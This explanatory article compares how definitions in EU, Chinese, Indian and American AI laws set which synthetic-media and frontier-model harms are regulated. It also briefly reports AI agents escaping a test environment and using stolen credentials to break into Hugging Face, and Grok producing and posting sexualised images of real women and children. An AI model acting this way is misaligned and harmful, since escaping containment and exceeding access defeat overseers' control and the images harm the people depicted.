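# How Threshold Definitions in AI Laws Decide Which Harms Fall Outside Regulation

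## How a definition decides what a law covers

A threshold definition is the provision in a law that a person, product or event must meet before any of the law's duties apply to it. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on such definitions more than most, because legislators seldom want to regulate all software. They attach duties to something narrower, such as a "deep fake", a "frontier model" or a "consequential decision", and leave the rest alone. The European Union, China, India and several American states have all written such definitions since 2024, with quite different boundaries. When a harm falls outside a law's definition, the law's duties do not apply, so the exemptions from those duties are irrelevant.

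### One harm, step by step

Some apps can turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude picture, and a customer can use one on a colleague's photograph without her permission. The EU's AI Act, the general AI statute of 2024, did not explicitly ban such apps at first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

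A regulator starts with the definition. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The colleague's picture meets every part of this definition. The regulator then checks scope, meaning whom the ban applies to and when. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. This provider built the app to undress people, so it clearly meets the intent condition and must not sell the app in the EU.

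Someone whom the ban covers could still be exempt. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, allow for doctors who must depict a patient's body when the patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. The app's provider has no such reason, so enforcement begins. National authorities bring the case, but the European Commission's AI Office generally handles it instead if one corporate group built both the app and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the app is part of a very large online platform. The Office can inspect premises, demand documents, impose fines and add daily penalties until the company complies.

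If the app instead put the colleague in underwear, the ban would not cover the picture, however realistic, because the recitals exclude realistic, partially nude depictions where no intimate parts show. No one would then consider, under the ban, whether the provider had safeguards, whether the woman agreed or how many people saw the picture, although her distress may be much the same. Lawmakers limited the ban because it restricts freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business, and they defended it as "closely tailored". They settled that balance in the definition, so regulators will not weigh it again in her case.

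A system that doesn't meet a definition is exempt only from the duties that depend on that definition. Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures as artificial, has a wider threshold, so the underwear app still has to comply with it.

### Definitions and exemptions

A definition that excludes something from a law and an exemption that releases it can have the same result, but the process leading to that result differs.

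One difference between a definition and an exemption is who has to prove that it applies. Whoever alleges a breach normally has to prove that the definition covers the case, while whoever claims an exemption normally has to prove the exemption. The US Supreme Court applied this convention in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), an age-discrimination case, when it made the employer prove that it qualified for a statutory exemption. The convention has exceptions, particularly in criminal law, and drafters can reverse it. The AI Act does so for the largest models through a rebuttable presumption, which treats a model as covered unless its provider shows otherwise.

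The EU's AI Act lists certain sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, as high-risk. A provider whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must still write down its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request. The EU shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept these obligations, which are due to take effect with the rules for listed systems on 2 December 2027.

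An AI component in a product can be high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Lawmakers narrowed that term in 2026 because they thought the old wording covered too much. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer that decides its component is a convenience feature files nothing, because the new paragraphs do not require it to record that decision. If the decision is wrong, outsiders may first learn of it from an accident.

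A definition also affects what authorities can ask for. Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents that companies created or kept under the Act. If no duty applied, those documents may not exist. A regulator can usually request enough information to find out whether a definition covers a product, but it needs some reason to make the request.

Drafters use the word "except" in both definitions and exemptions, so it is a poor guide to which kind of provision one is reading. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion is part of the definition. The 2026 ban on *using* a system to make intimate images applies only to deployers, so the customer who used one at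 home, for private purposes, to undress a colleague in a photograph appears to fall outside it, even though the picture meets every other condition. Only the provider has broken the ban. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" likewise excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The parallel ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material has an exemption where national law recognises a "without right" defence. This defence protects, for example, police who generate such material for a criminal investigation, or testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. These people fall within the definition, so they need a legal ground to be exempt.

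### Proxies, rules and standards

Legislators usually care about something they cannot measure directly, so they regulate something related that they can. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for the danger of a crash. A limit of 50 km/h is a bright-line rule, so drivers know in advance whether they are obeying it, and police need only a speed camera to enforce it. But it is overinclusive, because it catches a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road at dawn, and underinclusive, because it misses someone doing 45 past a school in fog. An open standard such as "drive safely" would in principle sort both drivers correctly, but nobody can be sure what it requires until a court has looked at the particular drive.

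California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on catastrophic risk, applies to "frontier models". It identifies them by a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Justin Curl (2025) shows how this threshold could cover too much or too little. The statute appears to count the compute behind a base model towards the total of any company that adapts it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might therefore become a frontier developer by adapting one for customer service. Conversely, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with far less compute, so the small model could stay under the threshold.

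Curl also points out that a compute threshold, unlike a speed limit, can depend on information that isn't public. Alibaba never disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could work out which side of the threshold an adapted version is on.

Standards fail differently from rules. Another California law, AB 853, requires large platforms to detect and label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible". A screenshot can strip out the hidden data that identifies an image as artificial, and a platform could then argue that detection is no longer feasible. Curl worries that the qualifier might cancel the duty. He has a similar concern about "reasonable measures", a phrase in a California law on chatbots and minors. Courts tend to judge reasonableness by what the industry already does, which gives companies little incentive to do more. He proposes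 that state officials publish guidance before disputes arise. That would make the standards more like rules, and presumably more rigid.

Drafters can also combine exact and open terms. The EU's ban on intimate images pairs a fairly exact list of body parts with an open requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals tie adequacy to the state of the art, so the requirement should tighten as filtering improves. For large models, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that EU compute thresholds are lower than American ones and that EU regulators can also designate smaller models directly. Most companies can tell from the threshold whether they are covered, and regulators can use designation to reach some that it misses. This leaves companies just below the threshold with less certainty.

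### Outside the definition is not outside the law

A harm that falls outside an AI statute's definition may still be a crime, a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) or a breach of consumer protection law. The colleague in the underwear picture may have a claim under national rules on privacy, dignity or the right to one's own image. Those rules do not depend on the AI Act's definitions, and the EU expressly preserved them alongside the new ban.

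OpenAI has admitted that in July 2026 its AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and software. In September, a coalition of 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress about this and similar incidents. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's announcement of the letter, describes the agents' actions as probably criminal if a human had carried them out. Whether a human acted matters because most serious crimes require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count here. Civil law has moved a little faster. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

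General law is a seriously limited substitute for an AI statute because it mostly applies after the damage is done, and the claimant has to find the evidence. AI statutes tend to require risk assessments, labels, published safety plans and incident reports beforehand. Someone harmed by a system outside the definition can sue, but without the paperwork the statute would have required from the company.

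### The main instruments

A definition's legal status affects how firmly it binds and how easily officials can change it. A legislature passes statutes, and a ministry or agency makes delegated rules under powers that a statute gives it. Guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but they show how the enforcing authority interprets the law.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal status | In force | Term defined |
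|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Statute | 1 August 2024, with duties phased in to 2028 | Deep fake; general-purpose AI model; systemic risk |
| EU | Digital Omnibus on AI | Statute amending the AI Act | 27 July 2026; intimate-image ban from 2 December 2026 | Safety component; the banned intimate material |
| EU | Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI models | Non-binding guideline | Published July 2025 | General-purpose AI model |
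| EU | General Data Protection Regulation | Statute | Applied from 25 May 2018 | Decision based solely on automated processing |
| China | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | Delegated rule of four agencies | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated synthetic content |
| India | 2026 amendment to the Information Technology Rules | Delegated rule | 20 February 2026 | Synthetically generated information |
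| US (federal) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Statute | 19 May 2025; platform duties from 19 May 2026 | Digital forgery |
| California | SB 53 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Frontier model; catastrophic risk |
| California | Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Delegated rule | 1 January 2026; automated-decision duties from 1 January 2027 | Significant decision |
| New York | RAISE Act | Statute | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier model |
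| Illinois | SB 315 | Statute | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Frontier model |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Statute | From 1 January 2027, barring delay in court | Consequential decision |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | City statute | 1 January 2023; enforced from 5 July 2023 | Automated employment decision tool |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the notice that issued the country's labelling measures, defines AI-generated content broadly and includes text. But Article 2 applies the measures only to service providers already covered by one of three earlier sets of rules on algorithms and generative AI, so content can meet the definition even when the company that produced it does not have to label it. A ministry can also change a definition quickly. India's announced its amendment on 10 February 2026 under powers in the Information Technology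 Act 2000, as Bar and Bench (2026) reported, and the new definition took effect ten days later.

Three American states have frontier-model laws, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

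Colorado's date is the least certain. Its statute replaces a broader 2024 law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new statute. President Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome. As of June 2026, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had sued a state under that order.

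## Synthetic media in labelling laws: which content counts

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. The EU, China and India all require companies to label some of this material so that people can tell it is artificial. Unlike American laws on sexual and election deepfakes, these three laws apply whatever the subject. Whether they cover a piece of content can depend on its medium, how much someone altered it, whether it resembles something real, whether people would take it for authentic and, in India, whether the person who edited it acted in good faith.

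The EU's definition is in Article 3(60) of the AI Act. China's is in the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). India's is in its Information Technology Rules as amended in February 2026. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on the government portal Vikaspedia, reproduces India's definition word for word.

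| | EU: deep fake | China: AI-generated synthetic content | India: synthetically generated information (SGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | "image, audio or video content" | "text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes, or other information" | "audio, visual or audio-visual information" |
| Alteration | "AI-generated or manipulated" | "generated or synthesized using AI technology" | Any creation or change "using a computer resource", except routine or good-faith edits |
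| Resemblance | "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" | No condition | "any individual or event" |
| Appearance of authenticity | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | No condition | "appears to be real, authentic or true" |
| Intent | No condition | No condition | Good faith matters for the exclusions |

### Deep fakes in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose visibly or audibly that deep fakes are artificial. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate, even if nobody could mistake the result for reality. So a picture that isn't a deep fake may still carry a hidden mark, but its viewers won't see a label.

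The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the word "existing" to include invented people, although the word would seem to exclude them. A subject qualifies if it "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because a convincing picture of a fictitious person can deceive people too. The guidelines exclude only impossible subjects, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese. This reading suits the purpose of the duty, but it makes the word "existing" nearly redundant, since nobody would take a flying sphinx for authentic anyway. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could still decide that lawmakers meant the word literally.

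The Commission judges whether content "would falsely appear" authentic by its foreseeable audience, not by an average viewer. A video may meet this test if children or elderly people are likely to see it and would believe it, but a company that shows a video only to subscribers need not consider the general public. Context can also exclude realistic content from the definition of a deep fake. Cinema audiences don't expect the scenery to be real, so an AI-generated prairie behind a real actor is not a deep fake, but a digitally de-aged actor is.

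The maker's intent does not affect whether content counts as a deep fake. A company that uses a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate the staff has made a deep fake, even if it did not mean to fool them. The definition also covers deep fakes that are clearly artistic, satirical or fictional, but their makers can disclose the AI's role in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

### Generated content in China

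China's 2025 measures build on the central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which define "deep synthesis" as a technology, the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The examples range from chatbot answers to music generation and photo restoration. The 2025 measures cover AI-generated content just as broadly. Neither definition requires realism, so both include an AI-drawn cartoon dragon.

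Realism matters again at the labelling stage. Article 16 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to put a hidden identifier in everything their users generate or edit. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only for services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public", and lists them: writing and dialogue that simulate a person, voice imitation, face generation and swapping, realistic immersive scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter content. The test applies to the service, so nobody has to decide whether each picture is convincing.

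The 2025 measures add duties for the platforms where people post AI-generated content. A platform must check a file's metadata for the hidden identifier and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If the file has no identifier but the user declares that AI made it, the platform's notice should describe the content as possibly synthetic. If there is neither an identifier nor a declaration, but the platform detects traces of AI, the notice should call it suspected synthetic content.

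Cloned-voice videos of Lei Jun, the head of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, drew over 120 million views before China's labelling rules took effect, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported when enforcement began that companies including DeepSeek and Douyin had introduced watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

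### SGI in India

India's definition doesn't mention AI. It covers material that someone has "created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource", which would include a photograph spliced by hand in ordinary editing software. But the material must portray an individual or an event and be likely to pass for a natural person or a real-world event. An invented photograph of a hotel room shows neither, so it appears to fall outside the definition, although an advertiser who used it in the EU might well have to label it as a deep fake.

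The duties fall on intermediaries, the Indian term for companies that host or pass on other people's content. They must stop users from making or sharing prohibited SGI, such as child abuse material, forged documents and deceptive impersonations, and label all other SGI. Before publishing an upload, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is SGI and use technical tools to check the answer.

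The law firm Nishith Desai Associates compared the ministry's October 2025 draft with the final rules in *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). The final rules exclude written text, which the draft covered, and require a label to be prominent rather than to fill at least 10% of the content. The draft applied only to intermediaries that let users create or alter synthetic content, and the final rules add those that only let users publish or transmit it. The draft's labelling requirement also left out private and unpublished material, as Deepfake Watch (2025) noted. Nishith Desai Associates think the final wording could reach messaging and cloud storage services.

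The final rules also remove three kinds of activity from the definition:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, if it doesn't materially alter or misrepresent the content.
- Good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and educational, training or research material, if the result is not a false document or record.
- Changes made solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, such as subtitles or an audio description for blind viewers, if the material part of the original stays the same.

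Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* calls the exclusions "exemptions", but they limit the definition itself, so a lecturer doesn't have to declare a subtitled lecture and the platform doesn't have to label it or record why it went unlabelled. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, the exclusions are there to avoid covering routine digital practices. The government portal lists what the government wants to protect, including teaching, local-language content, assistive technology for disabled people and cheap tools for small businesses. It contrasts these with deception, invasion of privacy and threats to "national integrity".

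The exclusions make intent matter in a definition that otherwise ignores it. The same colour adjustment can correct a dim photograph or make a healthy candidate look ill. A platform has to guess the motive from the file, probably without the original to compare it with. The second condition, that the edit must not materially misrepresent the content, helps somewhat because a platform could in principle judge that from the evidence.

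For now, the ministry explains these boundaries in a list of frequently asked questions, where it gives the example that brightening a photograph does not make it SGI. In August 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) that the ministry might adopt a rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its clarifications, advisories and guidelines. Platforms would then have firmer answers, and the ministry could adjust the practical reach of the definition without amending it.

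### WITNESS's criticism

In the consultation on the draft, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, objected to sorting content into "AI or not-AI" and wanted rules about how people create, disclose and use it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wanted the ministry to withdraw the draft. After the final rules appeared, WITNESS welcomed the removal of text, the exclusion of routine editing and the end of the 10% label in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026). Its remaining objections are mostly about who has to apply the definition, and with what tools.

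Large platforms must verify users' declarations, which in practice means running detection software. WITNESS's own benchmark found that such tools perform inconsistently across file types and contexts, with many false alarms and misses. WITNESS (2025) had already asked the ministry to drop automatic verification for this reason. Even a perfect detector would not apply the test in the rules, because it would find traces of AI in a documentary photograph that someone had cleaned up in good faith. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* describes a similar case, in which someone altered an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran with an editing tool, and opponents then used detection results to discredit the photograph and the protesters.

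WITNESS would prefer AI developers to attach a record of each edit as it happens, in an open format that any platform could read. The Indian rules require permanent metadata where feasible, but its purpose is to identify the intermediary whose system made or changed the file, so it wouldn't show whether the AI had translated a speech or invented it. WITNESS also points out that the same three-hour takedown deadline can apply to any AI-assisted content, whether the complaint is about child abuse or defamation, and that users have no guaranteed appeal.

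Under the rules, platforms only have to make reasonable and proportionate checks. But a platform that "knowingly" lets unlabelled synthetically generated information through can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, and the rules don't explain what counts as knowing. Nishith Desai Associates expect cautious platforms to label too much, which would lead users to ignore the labels.

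### Five items under the three definitions

#### A cloned voice in a phone scam

A scammer clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. In the EU this is a deep fake, because it is AI-made audio that resembles an existing person and convinces the listener. The Commission treats anyone who regularly makes money from an activity as acting professionally, so a habitual scammer is a deployer and has to label the voice, but he won't do it. The provider of the cloning tool must add a hidden mark, but the father can't hear it. If an AI agent conducts the whole conversation, Article 50(1) also requires its provider to design it to disclose that it is an AI.

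China's 2022 provisions list voice imitation among the services that need a conspicuous label. However, the 2025 measures let the provider put that label in the tool's interface, where a phone scammer would see it but the victim would not. A downloaded file must contain a label unless the user asks for a copy without one. Article 9 lets the provider supply that copy if the service agreement makes the user's responsibilities clear and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it through an online platform, but this duty doesn't cover phone calls.

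In India, the cloned voice counts as synthetically generated information (SGI), and it is prohibited because it deceptively misrepresents someone's identity. A company offering voice cloning online would have to take technical measures to prevent such content, but no such company is involved if the scammer runs the software on his own computer. In all three places, the call meets the definition but escapes the labelling system, because the person best placed to label it is the one committing the fraud.

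#### An AI-written news article

The EU's definition of a deep fake doesn't include text, so an article can't qualify as one. The second part of Article 50(4) sets a separate, narrower rule for text. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest". An email, an internal report or a chatbot's news summary for one user isn't published. A fantasy novel doesn't inform anyone on a matter of public interest, and advertising copy usually doesn't either. However, the Commission reads "public interest" broadly. Its examples include a storm warning, a comparison of diets for people with a disease, and a listed company's report to investors.

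Text is then exempt if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling, and the exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Deep fakes have no such exemption, so an editor who approves an AI-generated interview in a politician's voice still has to label it.

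An AI-written article on a town's budget needs a label if it appears on an unattended website, but not if an editor has properly checked it. If the editor misses an error, readers have no warning that AI wrote the article. Someone who posts AI-written political news purely as a hobby doesn't need to label it either, because the duty applies only to professional use.

China's labelling rules cover the article. They require a conspicuous label for "smart writing" services that simulate a person, and anyone who posts the article on a platform must declare that it is AI-generated. But if a user copies the text into a new post, the hidden identifier stays behind in the original file. The platform then depends on the user's honesty or on its own ability to recognise AI prose.

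India's labelling rules don't cover the article because it is text. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes that intermediaries' older duties on unlawful text still apply, so they cover a defamatory article, but nobody has to label it. The exclusion spares an enormous amount of harmless writing, but it fits less well with the government's own description of the threat. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the threats from deepfakes included synthetic text as well as audio and video, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

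#### An invented person's profile photo

A profile photo might show the synthetic face of a man who doesn't exist. India's definition fits this case well, because the picture only has to be indistinguishable from "a natural person", not from a particular one. China's rules specifically include face generation. In the EU, the photo counts if one accepts the Commission's reading of "existing". Otherwise, it fails the resemblance requirement.

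The user's purpose matters more in the EU. A company that invents customers to praise its products is a deployer and must label their faces, but a man who uses the photo on a dating site for private reasons is not a deployer and doesn't have to label it. The Commission says the deployer's duties don't cover, for example, deep fakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity, so the size of the audience doesn't decide whether the duties apply. The photo may still contain the provider's hidden mark, but the people he writes to are unlikely to look for it.

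#### A real video with a false caption

Suppose someone posts genuine footage of a flood from years ago and writes that it shows a neighbouring city last night. All three definitions exclude the video because nobody has generated or altered it. Nor do these laws regulate captions for being false. If AI wrote the caption, China's measures would cover it, and the EU's text rule might too if a professional published it without review. Even then, labelling the caption as AI-generated would not show viewers that the footage is old.

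Other laws don't obviously fill the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act lists marking deceptive images and video among the steps that very large platforms can take against serious risks. The Commission points out that this covers material made with any tool, not only AI. But the material still has to be "generated or manipulated", and the flood video is neither. In India, Nishith Desai Associates include video or audio with misleading captions among the forms that prohibited SGI can take. That would cover a synthetic flood video with a false caption but not a real one, because the video must first meet the definition of SGI. China bans using deep synthesis to spread fake news, so the ban doesn't cover fake news spread without it.

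Anyone can write a misleading caption without skill or AI, so better image generators won't affect this gap in labelling laws. Readers who have learned to look for AI labels may even trust a video with a misleading caption more because it has no label.

#### A lightly retouched photo of a politician

If a campaign uses an AI tool to brighten a candidate's portrait and smooth a few wrinkles, the Commission doesn't normally treat the result as a deep fake. It mentions lighting, colour and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" as examples of small edits that have little effect on whether people find a picture authentic or truthful. The judgement depends on context. Removing a passer-by from the background of a portrait is usually minor, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may not be, particularly if they remove the person who made the photograph important.

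India's law reaches the same result through its exclusions. The portrait meets the main part of the definition because someone altered it with a computer and it looks like a real person. The exclusions then exempt it as routine or good-faith editing, provided the edits do not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the content (ministry FAQ, quoted in ThePrint, 2026). Smoothing the skin of a candidate whose age or health is an election issue could be a hard case under either law.

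Under China's rules, image enhancement is a form of deep synthesis, so the tool must add a hidden identifier. It needn't add a visible label, because the edit doesn't "significantly change personal identification characteristics". When the campaign posts the portrait, the platform must check for a hidden identifier and display a notice if the metadata makes clear that the content is synthetic. On this wording, the portrait could get a visible label when posted even though it didn't need one when made, depending on how the tool records its edits in the metadata.

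### Where China's wider definition stops

China's definition covers text, cartoons and invented faces regardless of how realistic they are, and it leaves out less AI-generated content than the other two. But it applies only to content made with AI, so it doesn't cover a forger who works by hand or hires a voice impersonator, even though the victims are just as deceived. India's phrase "computer resource" covers the forger who uses ordinary editing software, but not the impersonator.

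The labelling duties also fall mainly on service providers, and someone who runs a downloaded open model at home is not obviously providing a service. Users must declare synthetic content only when they post it on a platform, and until then perhaps nobody else knows it exists. A user can also avoid the label by requesting an unlabelled copy, though the provider's log could later help an investigator find that user.

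Labels also work only against deception. If a stranger puts a woman's face on a nude body and visibly labels the picture "AI-generated", he has complied with the labelling rules but still humiliated her. China's 2022 provisions partly address this. Article 14 requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, but it doesn't require the services to check whether users did so.

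## Synthetic media in laws on sexual and political fakes

Laws on sexual and political fakes go further than labelling by punishing people who publish the fakes, making platforms remove them or banning the software that produces them. In the United States, these laws have to survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, so legislators define the material more narrowly than the EU, China and India do in their labelling rules.

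### Digital forgeries in American law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It has one offence for authentic images and another for fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries" and defines by three conditions.

The depiction must show an identifiable individual, so a face, a likeness or some other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, must appear with the body. A nude picture of an invented woman therefore doesn't count, although in the EU it could need a label as a deep fake.

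The image must also be intimate, a term the Act defines by borrowing from a 2022 statute that lets victims of leaked images sue. The definition covers uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, sexually explicit conduct, and sexual fluids on or from someone's body. It doesn't include buttocks, underwear or swimwear.

Finally, a reasonable person who views the image as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Drawings and clumsy composites fail this test. The method doesn't matter, so a fake made with ordinary editing software can qualify as well as one made with AI. It is less clear whether the definition covers a realistic nude of a former partner with "AI-generated" printed across it. If the label counts as part of the "whole", the image falls outside the definition. A court could instead compare only the depicted body with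 a photograph, which seems closer to what Congress wanted.

Publishing a digital forgery of an adult is a crime only if that person didn't consent to publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The forgery must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm, which can be purely psychological. The maximum sentence is two years. Threatening to publish a forgery can also be a crime, but making one and keeping it is not.

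### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties also apply to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not to email or broadband providers.

This duty appears to cover more material than the crime does. It applies to an "intimate visual depiction", and the realism test is part of only the term "digital forgery". *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that platforms would have to remove more than the Act criminalises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, seems to read it broadly. Its guide for businesses describes digital forgeries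 as images that someone created or altered with software, without mentioning that they must be indistinguishable from real ones. On that reading, a platform has to remove a visibly fake nude even though the user who posted it committed no crime by doing so.

Platforms have little reason to dispute whether an image meets the definition. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act gives them limited guidance on what evidence to consider or how confident they must be that it covers an image. A platform that wrongly refuses a removal request risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith has immunity. The Act gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal. Even if the realism test keeps a satirist out of prison, a platform may still remove the image.

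It is less clear whether victims of forgeries can sue. The Act doesn't expressly let them, and it is unsettled whether the 2022 statute covers fakes, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

### Enforcement in 2026

When the removal duty took effect, the FTC (2026) launched a website for complaints about platforms. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which still directed victims to the site. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far.

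The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The Act doesn't prohibit such tools, so the FTC accused the companies of failing to provide a removal process. That accusation holds only if a nudify site also publishes or hosts its customers' pictures. A tool that delivers each picture privately to the customer who ordered it would be harder to fit into the definition of a covered platform.

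The Justice Department has seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, June 2026). In September, a court sentenced James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that investigators found over 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting child abuse, and those crimes must account for most of the sentence. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether his pictures were indistinguishable from real ones.

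### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated for the New York Times that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

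The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and thought that 101 of those probably showed children. At those rates, the 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualised ones, of which about 23,000 would probably show children.

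Neither total is a count of digital forgeries. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions, or with visible sexual fluids. Images of people in underwear or swimwear are outside the Act however realistic they are, unless they also show explicit conduct or fluids. CCDH did not publish a separate figure for images that meet the Act's definition. It also never saw the original photographs or the users' requests, as Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* noted, so it couldn't tell which images showed real people or whether those people had consented. Its estimate excludes drawings and visibly artificial pictures, which would fail the realism test anyway.

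The Act requires "uncovered" body parts, but CCDH's examples included people in transparent clothing, so a court would have to decide whether a body visible through fabric is uncovered. Everyone on X could also see that Grok had posted the pictures, so few viewers would have mistaken them for photographs. This probably wouldn't matter, because the Act's wording concerns the depiction and not the viewer's beliefs, but a defendant could argue that the "whole" depiction includes the account name.

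The criminal provision was already in force in January, so users who published digital forgeries could have faced prosecution, but X had no removal duty under the Act until May. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Act leaves sexual images of children, including some drawings, to other federal laws.

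### The EU's ban on tools

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban undressing tools. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, after the Grok wave, and the European Parliament wanted something similar (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*). The ban is Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act and applies from 2 December 2026.

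The EU has kept a realism test in a looser form, so the ban applies only if the intimate material that a system makes is "realistic". Under the recitals, a depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a "credible real-life manner", even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's real one. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies don't count as realistic.

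| Image | US digital forgery? | Material under the EU ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a real person | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic image showing only bare buttocks | No | Yes |
| Realistic image in a bikini or underwear | No, unless it shows sexual fluids or explicit conduct | No, unless it shows explicit activity |
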